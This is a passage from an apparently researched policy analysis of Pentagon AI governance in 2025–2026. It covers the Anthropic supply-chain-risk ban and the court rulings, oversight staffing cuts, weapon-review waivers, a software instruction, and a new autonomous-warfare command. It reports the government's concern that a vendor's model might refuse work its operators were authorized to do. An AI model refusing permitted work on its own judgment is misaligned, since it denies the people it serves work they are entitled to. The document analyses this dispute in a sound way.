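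By 26 February the Pentagon had given Anthropic an ultimatum. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) connected it with the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president make companies put defense orders first. Hegseth instead announced he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger government systems. He issued the formal determination on 3 March, four days after the announcement, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

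Reuters' *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026) describes a memo that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, sent to senior leaders on 6 March. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify by a 180-day deadline that they had stopped using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work. Davies allowed exemptions only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", for critical activities with no workable alternative. She also told officials to start with systems that support critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defense. This priority suggests she thought Claude might be in some of those systems, though its use there could have been anything from routine paperwork to analyzing sensor data.

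Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. She wrote that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it, and could state no basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her decision and reports that the decision was still in effect in late September.

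The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorized. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also said they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

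Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before finding reasons for it. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. When Morse wrote on 20 November, the ban on Claude was in force for Pentagon work but not for the rest of the federal government.

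This is the clearest case of the Pentagon acting on its new wording. In January Hegseth had redefined "responsible AI" to mean, in part, models without vendors' limits on lawful military use. By March he had banned a major supplier that insisted on two such limits. The department accepted the disruption this caused, including the work of removing Claude from its own systems and its contractors'.

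The dispute doesn't show that the Pentagon planned to put Claude in a fully autonomous weapon or use it to watch Americans, because a department can reject a vendor's veto on principle. An army would also object to a truck maker deciding where its trucks may go, although a truck maker can't build in a refusal to drive, whereas Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. The two sides were arguing about who sets the limits, and the appeals court did not decide whether Anthropic's two limits were wise.

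The former officials warned that other companies will now avoid building in safeguards for fear that the Pentagon will punish them too. The prediction is plausible, but confirming it would require evidence from other companies' contracts, few of which are public.

### The offices that oversee AI

The 2022 Pathway set out 64 lines of work for putting the AI ethics principles into practice. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, explains that the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) was to supply guidance while the services and agencies did most of the work. One of the first tasks they completed was appointing people to lead it.

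CDAO's Responsible AI Division has been too small to do much of this. Only three of the ten posts authorized in 2023 were filled by February 2026, and the department was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing", according to a passage of GAO's report quoted by KJZZ. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI that month. Three people can't give much help to hundreds of projects, though the services also have their own staff for responsible AI.

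A likely cause of the empty posts is the freeze Hegseth imposed on 28 February 2025, which stopped managers from filling any vacant civilian post without his approval. His memorandum was only a month old, too recent to explain them. Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports that GAO later found the department had no plan to assess how its workforce cuts affected its work. Hegseth could have let the division hire if he had considered it essential, so the vacancies are still some evidence of his priorities.

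Some of the problems began before Hegseth took office. In November 2024, under Biden, the Pentagon's Inspector General said in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* that CDAO was overdue with an AI policy and a plan to carry out the 2023 adoption strategy. The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services and agencies discussed shared problems, stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025, under Hegseth.

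ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that during the council's lapse, four of the ten parts of the Pentagon that GAO surveyed ran into problems that joint discussion could have eased. One recurring problem was that offices interpreted the responsible AI guidance differently. GAO wants a charter that sets the council's duties and meeting schedule, to keep it from lapsing again.

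In August 2025 the Pentagon moved CDAO, which had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* recounts that the 2021 memo creating the office was meant to "empower" it, and some analysts feared that the move would bury its work. Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting second-in-command, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change let the office "move much more quickly". Both could be right, because an office can deliver software faster while losing influence over other offices' safeguards.

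GAO's survey of ten projects, including automatic target recognition and AI agents, gives the best view of individual projects. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to apply the six tenets of responsible AI, and six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. But four said that their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, when a team may not yet have a monitoring plan. GAO selected the ten from 378 projects, so the results don't show how common these gaps are, and there is no matching survey from 2023 to show whether they grew.

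The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation lost staff through a more deliberate decision. It checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions, and it reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 staff to about 45, citing a review that found redundant and non-essential functions. The administration later proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds as well. The services still run most tests themselves, so the main loss is in independent checking. A service that wants its new drone approved has a reason to interpret an unclear test result generously, and the smaller office has fewer people to challenge that reading.

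The Pentagon also planned to close its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and a related policy office, according to press reports in March 2025. It had set up the center under Biden to help commanders prevent civilian casualties and learn from those that occurred. Congress had written the center into law, so the Secretary can't abolish it by memorandum, though he can leave it with little staff or influence.

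The test office and the civilian-protection offices didn't work mainly on AI, but they matter to human judgment over the use of force. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to estimate how many civilians are in the area, which civilian-harm specialists help with, and how often the software picks the wrong target, which testers help with. With fewer specialists and testers, the commander would still exercise judgment, but with worse information.

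### Waivers and weapon reviews

Hegseth introduced the Barrier Removal Board in a speech at SpaceX in Texas on 12 January 2026. He called it a "SWAT team" and said "we are blowing up" barriers. According to a War Department account, he said his department would treat barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks, along with barriers in contracting, data sharing and permission to run software on military networks.

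No specific requirement that the board has waived appears to be publicly known. The board may have granted waivers without announcing them, or officials who expected to be overruled may have approved requests themselves, leaving nothing for the board to waive. The board may also have done little. A list of its waivers would help settle the matter, particularly if it showed whether they concerned office paperwork or weapons tests.

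Congress should know more than the public about how the Pentagon uses Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2026 defense act includes the section on notifying Congress of waivers under the directive, and the previous year's act requires periodic reports on lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves or deploys. No completed review or waiver seems to have become public. This is weak evidence of a change under Hegseth, because his predecessors also published little about such reviews.

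The September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons is one of the few documents that show how he is changing reviews. He set a ten-day target for legal reviews and told officials to reuse approvals, test results and safety measures from other services and agencies when commanders face the same threat, ExecutiveGov reports. This could save months without reducing safety if the system and conditions are the same. But a jammer that the Army tested in an empty desert may disrupt aircraft near a city, so the benefit depends on how carefully officials compare the two settings. The ban on repeat safety reviews has an exception for changes that create new risks, which allows that comparison.

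### Operations and incidents

US commanders already use commercial AI in war. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Claude in Operation Epic Fury through Maven Smart System, Palantir's software platform. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find and identify objects in images and video. GAO says Maven helps commands locate objects and points analysts to unusual activity almost as it happens.

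The operation shows how central these tools have become, but not how much people checked their output. An officer might spend twenty minutes on each suggestion or approve a long list in a few seconds, and both would fit the official assurance that a human makes the critical decisions. Investigators would need logs of how long reviewers took and how often they rejected a suggestion to tell the difference. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the software was excellent or that nobody was really checking, so investigators would also need to know how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong.

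Incident reports would help with that last point, but the Pentagon publishes no central record of failures and near misses involving military AI. The Senate committee's defense bill would create one. Until it exists, it is hard to judge safety from a lack of known accidents, or a decline in safety from a single leaked one.

### The software instruction of September 2026

The best evidence for continuity is the instruction "Accelerated Mission Software". Davies, who had carried out the ban on Anthropic in March, signed it on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the 37-page instruction encourages the use of AI to write software under certain conditions. Developers must treat code from an AI model as "unverified input", and a person must review and approve any change AI makes to functions that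 safety or security depends on.

The reported passages don't contain the label "responsible AI". They nevertheless cover much of what the five principles of 2020 asked for.

| 2020 principle | Requirement in the 2026 instruction | What the reported text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Developers stay "fully accountable" for code that AI writes or changes | The responsibility of commanders who use the software |
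| Equitable | Tools flag "unintended bias" for staff to deal with | Any test of how much bias is too much |
| Traceable | Teams record the models, versions and main datasets they used | A duty to understand how a model reached its output |
| Reliable | AI code goes through the same kinds of review and security testing as other code; staff check performance before and during use | A common performance standard |
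| Governable | Staff monitor performance continuously during operation | A way to switch the system off |

Some of the old vocabulary survived too. The phrase "unintended bias" comes almost word for word from the 2020 principles, and "bias" here has its older meaning of an unintended error, rather than the ideological tuning that Hegseth attacked in January. The instruction also gives "traceability" as a reason for the records. A search for "responsible AI" alone would therefore miss most of what carried over.

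The new rule is also firmer than the six tenets it resembles, because it is a formal instruction with duties for all parts of the department, while the tenets rest on a memo. Three of the ten teams in GAO's survey didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems, and AI-enabled software must now be monitored. MeriTalk reports that companies supplying approved AI services must also let designated officials audit and monitor their use.

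This evidence has limits. An engineer who approves a code change isn't exercising judgment over the use of force, even if the code ends up in a missile. Much of the instruction is ordinary good practice for any organization that lets AI write software, and officials may have taken it from the software industry rather than from the Pathway. The instruction had also been in force for less than three months by early December 2026, too short to learn whether busy developers follow it.

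### The Autonomous Warfare Command

*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that by the start of July 2026 Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems. On 30 September he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at Quantico, Virginia. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The military then had 11 combatant commands and had last created one in 2019.

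The command doesn't exist yet. Its planning team, Project Agincourt, reports directly to Hegseth. In its memo of 30 November, the team set deadlines of 4 December for sending guidance to the armed forces and 31 December for consulting Congress about special purchasing powers. Vincent reports that the team also noted that the Secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act. National Law Review explains that the president can create a combatant command under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its four-star commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

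These plans fit the 2026 AI strategy's language of speed, and they go beyond language to involve senior posts and careers. The Army has already told its staff to speed up work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and supply boats so that they can be fielded by fiscal 2028, which begins on 1 October 2027. But support for drones can coexist with concern for human judgment. The Senate committee wanted both a similar command and stronger rules on human judgment in the same bill.

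The more useful test is whether review capacity grows with the number of weapons. Suppose the number of new autonomous weapons that need senior review rose from five a year to fifty. Each weapon needs two such reviews, so the load would rise from ten reviews a year to a hundred. Without more staff, officials would have to approve weapons in broad groups, spend less time on each, or ask for more waivers.

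The Senate version would give its command authority over operational testing. The people running the tests would then know the weapons well, but they would work for an organization whose purpose is to get those weapons into service. The shrunken central test office would therefore become more important as an independent check.

### Before, with and after the January wording

| Timing | Change | Likely effect on caution |
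|---|---|---|
| Before: November 2024 | Inspector General finds AI policy and plan overdue | Weaker practice under the older wording |
| Before: late 2024 to August 2025 | Responsible AI council doesn't meet | Weaker, then partly restored |
| Before: February 2025 | Civilian hiring freeze | Weaker, though not aimed at AI |
| Before: March to May 2025 | Moves against the civilian-harm offices; test office cut by about half | Weaker |
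| Before: August 2025 | CDAO moves down one level | Unclear |
| With: January 2026 | Barrier Removal Board; "any lawful use" demand | Weaker on paper; board's effect unknown |
| After: February and March 2026 | Ultimatum to Anthropic, then a ban | One vendor's limits removed as a check |
| After: September 2026 | Software instruction takes effect | Stronger on paper |
| After: September 2026 | Faster counter-drone approvals | Less duplication, with some added risk |
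| After: September to December 2026 | Planning for the Autonomous Warfare Command | Depends on capacity for reviews and tests |

The largest known losses of oversight staff came before the January 2026 AI strategy. When Hegseth halved the test office, the latest strategy was still the 2023 adoption strategy, which used "responsible AI" eight times, so anyone relying on strategies to warn of a change would have learned of it late. The 2026 strategy reads more like a statement of priorities he was already acting on than the start of a new policy.

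With contracts, the words came before the action. Hegseth put the demand for "any lawful use" in a memorandum in January, the dispute with Anthropic became public in February, and the ban followed in March. The memorandum was a good predictor here because it backed the demand with an order, a deadline and a named official, whereas most of its statements about dominance had none of these.

The software instruction came eight months after the January memorandum and three months after NSPM-11. It resembles NSPM-11 in its attention to reliability and monitoring, but officials may have been working on it for much longer, so the timing alone isn't enough to conclude that NSPM-11 led to it.

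### Where the four phrases fall

The two-by-two table of terms and practices works only if each term was already in use and kept one meaning. Each condition fails for at least one of the four phrases.

| Phrase | Best-supported cell | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Term kept and practice kept, in relations with China; no cell fits the AI texts | Weak |
| Strategic stability | Term kept; practice could be continuity or decoupling | Very weak |
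| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Term kept and practice kept | Moderate for the rule, weak for its use |
| Responsible AI, older sense | Term dropped by Hegseth, with part of the practice kept under other names | Moderate |

On escalation, Hegseth agreed to military channels with China and talks followed, which is evidence of continuity in diplomacy. The word "escalation" was probably never common in AI strategies, so its absence from the 2026 texts shouldn't be classed as "term dropped". None of the six signs measures whether an automated system could start or widen a war. The most relevant facts, which will probably stay secret, are how missile-warning software passes on an alarm and whether Project Grant has limits on how hard it may press a rival.

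There is even less evidence that the Pentagon has acted on "strategic stability." The 2026 National Defense Strategy uses the phrase, but a government that valued stability would also do things that rivals can see, such as answering a hotline in a crisis or limiting weapons that threaten the other side's nuclear forces. A few meetings with Chinese officers don't show whether the phrase reflects a serious policy or is only polite language. War plans and nuclear procedures would be better evidence, but they are among the most closely guarded government documents.

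The standard on human judgment appears to remain binding, which is good evidence that the rule continued. It is much less certain that practice did. Cuts to testing and civilian protection may have reduced the information behind commanders' judgments, and the Anthropic ban removed one company's separate limit on autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon has also granted many waivers, this case belongs in the decoupling cell. Members of Congress who receive the waiver notices may already know whether it has. To judge whether practice changed, the public would need those notices, the revised directive, and records of who approved which attacks and how quickly.

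Hegseth kept the label "responsible AI" but changed its meaning, so each sense has to be compared with practice separately. Practice closely matches his new sense, and the ban on Anthropic is strong evidence of that. It matches the older sense only in part. Practice already fell somewhat short before 2025, when officials used the label freely while policies ran late and the council stopped meeting. Since then the central office has stayed weak, but most surveyed projects still apply the tenets to some degree, and the software instruction contains several of the same requirements without the label. GAO's staffing figures end in February 2026, and the full terms of most AI contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the older work still reaches the systems that troops use.
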